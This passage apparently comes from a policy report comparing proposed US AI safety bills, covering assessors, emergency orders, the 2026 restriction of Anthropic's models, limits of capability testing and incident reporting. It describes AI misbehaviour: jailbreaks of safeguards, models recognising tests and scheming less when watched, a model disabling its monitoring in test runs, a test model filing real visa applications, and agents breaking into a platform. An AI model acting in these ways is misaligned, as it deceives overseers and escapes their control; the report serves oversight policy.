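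Benefits are also hard to estimate, because the bill does not specify whose benefits count or what to compare them with. If a rival already sells a nearly identical model, for example, a new release adds little benefit and perhaps little risk. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, so a hundred separate attacks that each killed 20 people would not count.

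Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks, and a standard that ignored benefits could ban almost anything useful. But patients who take a drug get its benefits along with most of its risks. An AI model's developer and customers get many of its benefits, while most of the people who would die in an engineered pandemic might never have used the model.

An assessor could make the test workable by first calculating the probability of catastrophe at which the expected loss would equal the benefits. For a model with $8 billion of benefits and a possible $40 billion loss, that probability is 20 percent. The assessor would then judge whether the test results and safeguards comfortably support a probability well below 20 percent, which is easier than estimating the probability itself. The judgment would be easier still if every IVO had to consider the same list of catastrophes. Commerce could require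 this because the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for assessments. Commerce could also reject a weak method in advance, because each license applicant must submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the department must find every element of the plan adequate. Even so, Congress would do better to add a ceiling on the acceptable probability of catastrophe, regardless of the model's benefits.

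### One assessment, day by day

Suppose an IVO finds that an engineer acting alone could copy a company's model weights, and it recommends that two people approve any such transfer. The bill sets a deadline for each step that follows.

| Day | Step | Who gets the document |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO submits its report | The company and Commerce |
| 14 | The company describes what it has done or will do | The IVO |
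| 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is adequate | The company |
| 30 | The company files a post-assessment report, including the opinion | Commerce |
| 30 | The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the original report | The public |

The IVO has seven days from the company's response to give its opinion, so the opinion comes before day 21 if the company answers early. The public sees the original criticism, but the bill does not require anyone to publish the opinion on the company's response. For example, a reader could learn that the weights were easy to steal without learning whether the IVO thought the company had fixed the problem. The assessment material that Commerce holds would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

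Now suppose the company replies on day 14 that it will require a second approval next year, and the IVO calls this inadequate. The bill then requires only the filing and publication on day 30. The listed fines, of up to $1 million a day, are for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, answer it, or file and publish on time. A company that met these requirements could keep its weak security without being fined. Commerce might try to require more through regulation, because the bill directs it to write provisions on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs, and a court might not let Commerce use it to impose a new duty on developers.

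Ignoring the IVO's opinion could still hurt the company. If someone later stole the weights and used them in an attack, the victims could try to use the IVO's warning in a lawsuit as evidence of negligence. State attorneys general who opt in would also receive the assessment reports. Fear of either outcome might persuade a cautious board to act, but it would probably have less effect on a company racing to release a model before a competitor.

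The list of subsections enforced by fines also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general receive reports, which imposes no duty on developers, but omits the one that requires a developer to show Commerce the unredacted report on request. The Attorney General could seek an injunction against a developer that refused, but the fine would not apply.

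Assessments can also happen between regular reports. If a new ability or information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the IVO has seven days to submit a supplemental report. The company's reply and the IVO's opinion must reach Commerce within 21 days. The company doesn't have to publish the supplemental report. Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time, including one that checks another assessor's findings.

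### Who chooses and pays the assessor

A very large developer must "retain" an IVO, so it would choose the IVO and presumably pay it. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars any payment that depends on the results. It has no equivalent payment rule for IVOs, but Commerce must write rules on their conflicts of interest and funding, and must find that each applicant is independent from the AI industry before licensing it.

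That independence could be hard to maintain with so few customers. If six companies divided their work evenly among three IVOs, each IVO would have two clients and could lose half its income by offending one of them. This pressure would exist even if the IVO owned no shares in its clients. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and championed the IVO model, welcomed the bill and says it takes no corporate donations, though that doesn't determine how IVOs would be funded.

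Commerce must revoke an IVO's license if models the IVO verified turn out not to have met the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report weaknesses, perhaps even trivial ones, since a long list of recommendations would protect their licenses. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on the market for IVOs and on threats to their independence. Having Commerce assign IVOs to developers and collect the fees itself would be a better safeguard, because a developer could not then replace a strict IVO with a lenient one.

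The bill also bars lawsuits against a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except for death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused through willful misconduct. That standard is borrowed from a law that shields makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that followed the Act and Commerce's rules could not be liable. Someone who lost a business in a $5 billion cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if it had deliberately hidden the danger.

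The best argument for immunity is that few organizations would take the job without it. A small firm could not survive a claim for billions of dollars, and insurers might refuse to cover that risk. Victims could also still sue the developer. But the bill removes more liability than is needed to attract auditors. Congress could cap damages for careless mistakes and still let victims of any kind of loss sue IVOs for deliberate deception. The Act prohibits IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting their findings, but its fines apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its license, and perhaps prosecution under the general law against false statements to federal agencies.

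### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can also issue an order without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including those too small to need an IVO. An order can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in whole or in part.

Suppose an IVO reaches such a conclusion on April 1 and refers it by April 4, and the Secretary serves a provisional order on April 5. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The company has until April 15 to request a hearing. If it makes the request that day, the Secretary must decide by May 15. The provisional order ends on May 20, after 45 days, unless a final order replaces it. A final order issued that day would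 run for 90 days, until August 18. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Violating an order can cost up to $10 million a day. A company that defied the whole sequence from April 5 to August 18 could owe $1.35 billion for a single continuing violation. Anyone who willfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

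Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs, so the developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so anyone else who had already downloaded published weights could keep using them.

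The word "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A model that might help someone build a weapon in three years arguably presents a risk now. A court might require the disaster itself to be near, since otherwise "imminent" would add almost nothing. Congress could settle the question with a clearer definition.

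During a provisional order, courts could hear constitutional claims but could not otherwise review the order until the Secretary issued a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, the company might never get a ruling on whether the facts justified it. The bill limits the damage by prohibiting a second provisional order over substantially the same activity unless the facts are materially different. Some delay in court review is reasonable when a judge's mistake could contribute to mass deaths, but 45 days is a long time for a company to lose its main product.

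### The 2026 action against Anthropic's models

The federal government has already restricted frontier models without such a law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted cybersecurity partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one.

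On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign person could use either model. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

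The government and the company then negotiated. On June 26, Commerce let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic reported that the filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

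Anthropic maintained that the danger had been minor. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders could not easily compare it with the government's. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted soon after the shutdown that officials had not released the order, their reasons or its legal basis.

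The directive's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm called it novel to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item and remote access to one as an export. Commerce had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions still on its website. A bill pending in Congress would grant the power that the letter seemed to assume. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

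Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traced the difficulty to a mismatch between export law and cloud services. Export controls are designed for items that move from one country to another, but a model's weights can stay on an American server while people around the world use the model.

### Would the Act have prevented it?

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. A restriction that broke this rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

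The June letter effectively restricted two models' deployment, so the clause would apply if Commerce had acted wholly or substantially because of imminent catastrophic risk. The reported fear that hostile actors would use the models for cyberattacks could meet that test. But the government could argue that the letter concerned technology transfer and foreign military intelligence, and that nobody had predicted 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a court accepted this argument, the clause would not protect the developer. The government would therefore have some reason to describe its concerns vaguely as "national security" and avoid the Act's procedures.

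Those procedures would have given Anthropic some protections it lacked in June. Commerce would have had to describe the danger with reasonable particularity, explain what would end the order, and show Congress a copy within three days. At a hearing, the government would have had to prove its case. But the controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit for a provisional order. Under the Act, the company probably could not have challenged the facts in court during that time, and Commerce would not have had to publish the order.

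The clause would also do little about informal pressure. Mayer Brown reported that on June 26 another AI developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Declaring such a request unenforceable changes nothing because a company can already refuse it, though refusing is harder when a competitor has just lost its best products for two weeks.

Despite these gaps, the Act would improve on the June directive, mainly by giving Commerce a power designed for the purpose. Just Security argued that without broader safety rules for AI, the department might be limited to one-off private orders. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to all frontier developers. Congress could make the clause harder to evade by extending it to any restriction based on a model's dangerous capabilities, regardless of how the government labels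 the danger.

### Changes since July

In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported on August 24 that one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was seeking a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17.

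The July text sets no standard for isolating a model while its developer tests it, a gap that containment language would fill. Without such an amendment, the Commerce Department would have to decide whether to include a containment standard in its minimum requirements.

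## What can testing tell the government about risk?

S. 2938 would have government testers estimate how likely a model is to cause an incident, and the FRONTIER Act would have private assessors weigh a model's benefits against the probability of catastrophe. Both tasks require more than AI testing can currently deliver. Testers can often show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that it lacks one, and no laboratory test can measure how often people will use the ability to do harm.

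### How testers look for a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a particular threat, such as a novice trying to make a pathogen or an AI agent breaking into a company's network. Experts divide the threat into scorable tasks, such as explaining why an experiment failed or taking over a practice server. Testers run the model on each task many times, usually giving it tools like a web browser, and compare its results with those of human experts or earlier models.

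A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so testers often want a version without the usual safeguards. NIST reported in May 2026 that developers frequently gave models with reduced or no safeguards to CAISI. A separate test can measure how hard it is to get past the safeguards in the finished product.

Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning, as IFP, a think tank that studied CAISI's budget, has noted. They need to know whether the model solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. Agents also sometimes cheat, as CAISI's researchers have described on NIST's website.

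A test score measures a model's accuracy only on the questions in the test. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly has scored exactly 90 percent, but if the questions are a random sample of all similar ones, its success rate across the subject could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 96 percent. With 600 questions, the range narrows to about 88 to 92 percent. Test writers rarely choose questions at random, so the real uncertainty is larger. NIST's statistical guidance, as summarized by ExecutiveGov, distinguishes accuracy on the test from accuracy across all similar questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until March 2026, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

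### From ability to harm

A model that can do a dangerous task does not necessarily help a person do it. The person might have found the same information in a textbook, or might lack the manual skill to follow the model's instructions. And even a model that helps a great deal causes no harm if nobody tries to misuse it. For misuse, a simple formula keeps these questions apart:

extra incidents per year = N × s × (p₁ − p₀)

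A model adds an expected N × s × (p₁ − p₀) successful attacks per year, where N is the number of people who attempt an attack each year, s is the share who get past the model's safeguards, and p₀ and p₁ are their chances of success without and with the model. If 20 people a year try, 10 percent get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 1 to 3 percent, it adds 20 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years on average.

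A capability test measures none of these numbers directly, although a model that fails every task probably doesn't raise p₁ by much. Red-teaming gives some idea of s. Trials with human volunteers can estimate the difference between p₁ and p₀, which researchers call uplift. CAISI is seeking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift (NIST lists the document among the center's publications). Estimating N is a job for police and intelligence agencies. If N were 2,000 instead of 20, the same model with the same test scores would cause four extra incidents a year.

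### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift in the largest public randomized trial of its kind. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone and without instruction on tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

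The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who scored the tasks did not know which group each participant was in.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core process, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group's poor result was surprising because leading models already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The models frequently gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the AI users lost some trust in the models over the weeks.

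The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, however. So few people finished that the main comparison could detect only a very large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The partial results favored AI. About 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also reached that point about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that AI could have moderately reduced the chance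 of success or more than doubled it.

A government report based only on written tests would probably have exaggerated the danger from these models. But if officials applied this trial's results to the models of late 2026, or to people more practiced at getting good answers from them, they could lead Congress to underestimate the danger.

### Ten thousand clean runs

To estimate how often a model will do something dangerous on its own, testers can run it on many tasks and count the failures. But the most serious failures are likely to be rare, and a small number of runs reveals little about rare events.

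If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the usual 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes 10,000 test runs with no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by 10,000, or 0.03 percent. A model that performs a million comparable tasks a day could therefore still fail about 300 times a day. The test can't distinguish that rate from a true failure rate of zero.

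Testers would need 3 million runs without a failure to lower the upper bound to one failure a day. If each run cost $5, they would spend $15 million, about what CAISI had for all its work in fiscal 2026, according to IFP.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use, but customers give a model tasks that no tester thought of. If a model always fails in a situation that arises in one of every 50,000 real tasks, then a million tasks a day will produce 20 such failures a day. Repeating a test that omits this situation would not predict those failures, no matter how many times it was run.

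Attackers make this worse because they search for the model's weak points. If each attempt independently had a 0.03 percent chance of working, someone who made 2,000 attempts would have a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or publish it. Failures in real use therefore tend to cluster, whereas the formula treats them as independent.

Counting failures is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they will fail in everyday use. If one model switches off its monitoring software in 40 of 10,000 runs and its successor does so in 4, the successor is almost certainly less likely to do this on those tasks, whatever the rate is elsewhere. To turn such counts into the "likelihood" required by S. 2938, the Energy Department would also need data on how customers use each model and what goes wrong.

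### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human volunteers and 50 percent for guessing.

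A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if it changes the model's behavior, and some evidence suggests it can. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced the rule-breaking. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

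The researchers could study this partly because the model wrote out its reasoning. Testers may not always have evidence this good. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behavior.

### Effort and change

Test results also depend on how hard the tester tries. IFP pointed out that a model's performance increasingly depends on the software around it, so testers have to experiment with different setups to find the most it can do. The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, a tester who tries once will miss the ability 90 percent of the time, while one who tries 30 times will miss it about 4 percent of the time.

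Two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and the team that found the danger would usually be right. S. 2938 calls for standardized testing, which makes it easier to compare models. But a fixed procedure may not reveal what a new model can do, so testers would also need time to improvise. Their reports should state how many attempts they made and with what tools, because finding nothing after a month of testing is much stronger evidence than finding nothing after an afternoon.

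An AI model can also change after testing. ABC News contrasted AI testing with federal crash tests, in which researchers publish the results. A car's frame stays the same after its crash test, but developers update AI models frequently. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users excessively. The company admitted in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that its pre-release tests had generally looked good and that none specifically tracked flattery.

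Changes can make a model safer too. A test of Fable 5's safeguards from early June 2026 would have been out of date once Anthropic added its new filter, even though the underlying model was the same. Connecting a model to new tools can make it more dangerous, since an agent that can send money or run commands has more ways to do damage than a chatbot.

### Who could run the tests

The Energy Department is an obvious choice to test models for nuclear risks. Its laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, and they have classified computers and staff with security clearances. A developer can't easily check whether its model has answered a question about weapon design correctly, because the answer may be secret. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test models for knowledge of this kind. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that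 a filter the two had built together distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests.

S. 2938 also covers scheming and the erosion of civil liberties, and expertise in weapons is less useful for studying these. Khan warned that the government lacks usable arrangements for clearances and data-sharing to apply its secret knowledge to AI models. Setting these up could take longer than the 90 days the bill allows for opening the program.

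CAISI has more experience with frontier models. By May 2026 it had completed over 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*, and have since renegotiated them. The May 2026 agreements also allow tests after release and in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part through a joint task force, so CAISI can already draw on some of the Energy Department's knowledge.

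CAISI's main problem is that it is small. NIST describes six small teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026. IFP counted about $15 million for the center in fiscal 2026, its regular $10 million plus half of a two-year government loan. It also estimated what CAISI would need in order to carry out everything in the administration's AI Action Plan, which covers much more than testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a larger center with its own high-security computers.

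| Center | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | About $15 million |
| CAISI, administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million |
| Limited version, IFP's estimate | $26 million |
| Fully equipped version, IFP's estimate | $84 million |
| Enlarged center, Federation of American Scientists' estimate | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million |

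The figure for the UK institute is eight times CAISI's regular budget, based on a comparison by ABC News. Both think tanks want the center to grow, so their estimates may be too high. But the administration's request is close to IFP's figure for a limited center that could run basic tests for the most serious risks and do little else.

CAISI also lacks independence. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) includes a letter from Budd, a North Carolina Republican, about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and another White House official to help manage the center around April.

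The halt was partial, since NIST's list of publications includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and joint work with the UK institute. But a center whose managers can suppress its reports is a poor source of evidence for Congress.

Good test results are also useless if officials ignore them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI was only peripherally involved in the decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A law could require officials to consult CAISI before they restrict a model, and to explain any disagreement with its findings.

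Private assessors have more freedom to hire and publish, at least when their contracts allow it. Active Site, a private research group, led the trial by Hong and colleagues. But private groups need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would choose their own assessors. Khan argued that with only about five frontier labs to cover, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch.

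CAISI should probably lead the testing, with the Energy Department's laboratories handling classified nuclear questions and private groups doing specialized studies. S. 2938 would instead put the whole program in the Energy Department, though the bill wouldn't stop the department from asking CAISI for help.

### Keeping pace with releases

CAISI carried out 40 evaluations in the 20 months or so after its first agreements, or about two a month. At that rate, if Epoch AI's projection for 2026 is about right, the center could probably give every American model the bills cover at least one evaluation. But the total doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were, and "one model" often means a series of versions.

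Human trials are too slow to repeat for every version. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and GLM-5.3 on August 14, 59 days later. The laboratory phase of the trial by Hong and colleagues lasted 58 days, and they published their results six months after it ended. At that pace, a trial of GLM-5.2 that started on its release day would have finished its laboratory phase just before GLM-5.3 came out.

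Testers could instead run quick automated tests on every version and save the slow trials for models that show a large jump in ability. If Hong and colleagues had also recorded each model's scores on automated tests, later researchers could compare those scores with the trial results to judge when a new trial was worthwhile. A new model would still be on sale for some months before anyone knew how much it helped novices.

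The better-funded UK AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 AI systems since November 2023. In every system, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. But these jailbreaks were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time the experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours.

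Those figures are more informative than a pass or fail result. They show that developers can improve their safeguards a great deal in six months, and that a determined expert could still defeat them in a working day. The institute did this work without legal power to demand access to models. CAISI could probably match much of it under its existing agreements if it had a similar budget and could publish its findings. A mandate would matter most if a developer refused to take part or offered its model too late for a proper test.

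## Which incidents would developers have to report, and who could see the reports?

Tests before release will miss some dangers, so the government also needs a way to learn what goes wrong later. H.R. 9477 (the AI Incident Reporting Act) and the FRONTIER Act would both require developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department, but the bills differ on most details. H.R. 9477 covers more kinds of incidents and would bar governments from using a report against the company that filed it. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, and it would require faster reports and share them with state attorneys general.

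### What each bill covers

The U.S. House text of H.R. 9477 lists seven kinds of "reportable activity":

- behavior in which a model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown, or gain unauthorized access to tools or systems
- theft of model weights, an attempted theft with a credible chance of success, or a model's own attempt to copy its weights elsewhere
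- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, automate or greatly speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for national security or public safety
- capabilities that could materially help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
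- near misses that only luck or outsiders prevented
- anything else related to serious harm that the Commerce Department adds by rule

The FRONTIER Act has a shorter list. The U.S. House text defines a critical safety incident as unauthorized access to a model's weights (including changing or stealing them), harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control of a model, or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that California's similar definition counts a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Act does not have that condition.

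The FRONTIER Act doesn't define loss of control, while S. 2938 defines it so broadly that it covers ordinary errors. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. One lawyer could call this a loss of control because the model left its intended environment, while another could call it a mistake if the operators could have switched the model off at any time.

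Congress could borrow the definition of a control incident from the voluntary guidance that NIST and two security agencies published in October. As Hoefer explains, this is an incident in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures its operator uses to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An incident counts even if the agent affects no one outside the company. Actions that an attacker directs, for example by planting instructions in a web page the agent reads, do not count.

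The Commerce Department might not be able to adopt this definition on its own. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as narrow. The Act expressly lets the department decide what a report must contain, but not what counts as an incident.

The Act may also leave a gap during training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large training run, but the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If someone stole a partly trained model after 0.9 × 10^26 operations, the developer could argue that the stolen model was not yet a frontier model.

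### Reporting capabilities

Most incident-reporting rules concern events, but H.R. 9477 also requires reports about what a model can do, even if no one has used it that way. These reports could alert the government to a dangerous model before it goes on sale, because the bill covers any model the department designates, released or not.

However, officials might not learn much from the first reports. Because the department would choose which models to cover largely by these same capabilities, nearly every covered model would have something to report on the first day. Officials would learn more if the department set a measurable level for each capability, such as success on a certain share of hacking tasks, and asked for a new report when a model rose well above it. Without such levels, a developer wouldn't know whether a slightly better version of a model called for another report. Sidhu and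 colleagues list a related question, whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, among the field's unsolved problems.

H.R. 9477 also gives companies some reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. A developer must report only what it "knows, or reasonably believes", and the bill doesn't require testing. A company that never asked its model about pathogens might truthfully say it had nothing to report. A testing requirement such as the one in S. 2938 would make this harder.

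The FRONTIER Act puts information about capabilities in documents other than incident reports. Developers' transparency reports cover released models. For models used internally, large frontier developers must send the department summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments at least every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes and the department accepts. These summaries matter because a developer may use a model for its own research for months before selling it. But the Act doesn't specify how thorough the assessments must be, and smaller frontier developers don't have to send summaries.

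### Near misses

Many definitions of an AI incident, including those in the European Union's AI Act and from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, require harm to have occurred. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that waiting for harm is too late for some dangers. A developer may see its model help a user with a weapon, or discover that someone has copied the model's weights, without ever seeing the damage that follows. The paper proposes that companies report a danger before it causes harm when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences.

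The two bills lead to different results in this hypothetical case. A customer persuades a model to explain how to produce a dangerous virus. The instructions are correct, and he could not have found them elsewhere. He orders the DNA he needs, but the supplier becomes suspicious, refuses to ship it, and calls the AI company.

Under H.R. 9477, the company would have to report this within seven days, probably on two grounds. The model had shown a capability that could help people obtain biological weapons, and only a third party had prevented a disaster. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company probably would not have to report it, because nobody had accessed or tampered with the weights, nobody had been harmed, and the model had obeyed its user without deceiving its developer. The Act's duty to call law enforcement wouldn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. If the supplier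 had shipped the DNA and 60 people had died, the company would have had 72 hours to report.

H.R. 9477 handles this case much better. Near misses are also far more common than disasters, so they give officials more to learn from. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Rates for AI may be quite different, but a law that required reports only after major harm would probably still miss most of the evidence.

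H.R. 9477 defines near misses narrowly, excluding any case in which the developer's own safeguards helped prevent the harm. Suppose a company has three filters against weapons requests, and each independently lets through one dangerous request in ten. Out of 1,000 such requests, about one gets past all three filters, and about nine get past the first two before the third stops them. Those nine would show that the company was relying on its last filter, but they would not count as near misses. The October guidance would cover more such cases because it defines a near miss as any event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. However, it applies only to an AI agent's own actions.

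The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. It warns that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. A proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would also make reporting compulsory only for high-consequence events, such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a short list of reportable incidents, but a flood of trivial reports would help nobody. H.R. 9477 mostly avoids this problem for near misses by covering only those that pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. The objection applies better to the bill's first category, which has no such requirement and could cover every attempt by a model to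 get around a minor safeguard.

### Behavior during tests

In tests, developers deliberately try to make their models misbehave. Requiring a report each time a model did so would penalize careful testing, so both bills exclude some test results.

H.R. 9477 excludes attempts to evade oversight from reporting only if testers elicited them solely through an evaluation designed for that purpose, the model was not in production use, and the behavior does not indicate how the model would act in real use. The last condition is difficult to satisfy. If a model switched off its monitoring software in 40 of 10,000 runs of a test meant to provoke this, the company would need some reason to think that the model would never do the same for customers. An honest company will often be unsure, and one that wants to avoid a report can persuade itself that the test was unrealistic.

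The FRONTIER Act would exclude those 40 runs even if the company were certain that the model would do the same when customers used it, because the act excludes all deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If a model deceived its developer during an ordinary coding test, the exclusion would not apply, but the developer would have to report the deception only if it showed materially increased catastrophic risk. H.R. 9477 is again more useful to the government, since deliberate tests are one of the best ways to discover deception. The department could reduce the paperwork by accepting one report for a whole series of tests.

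### When the clock starts

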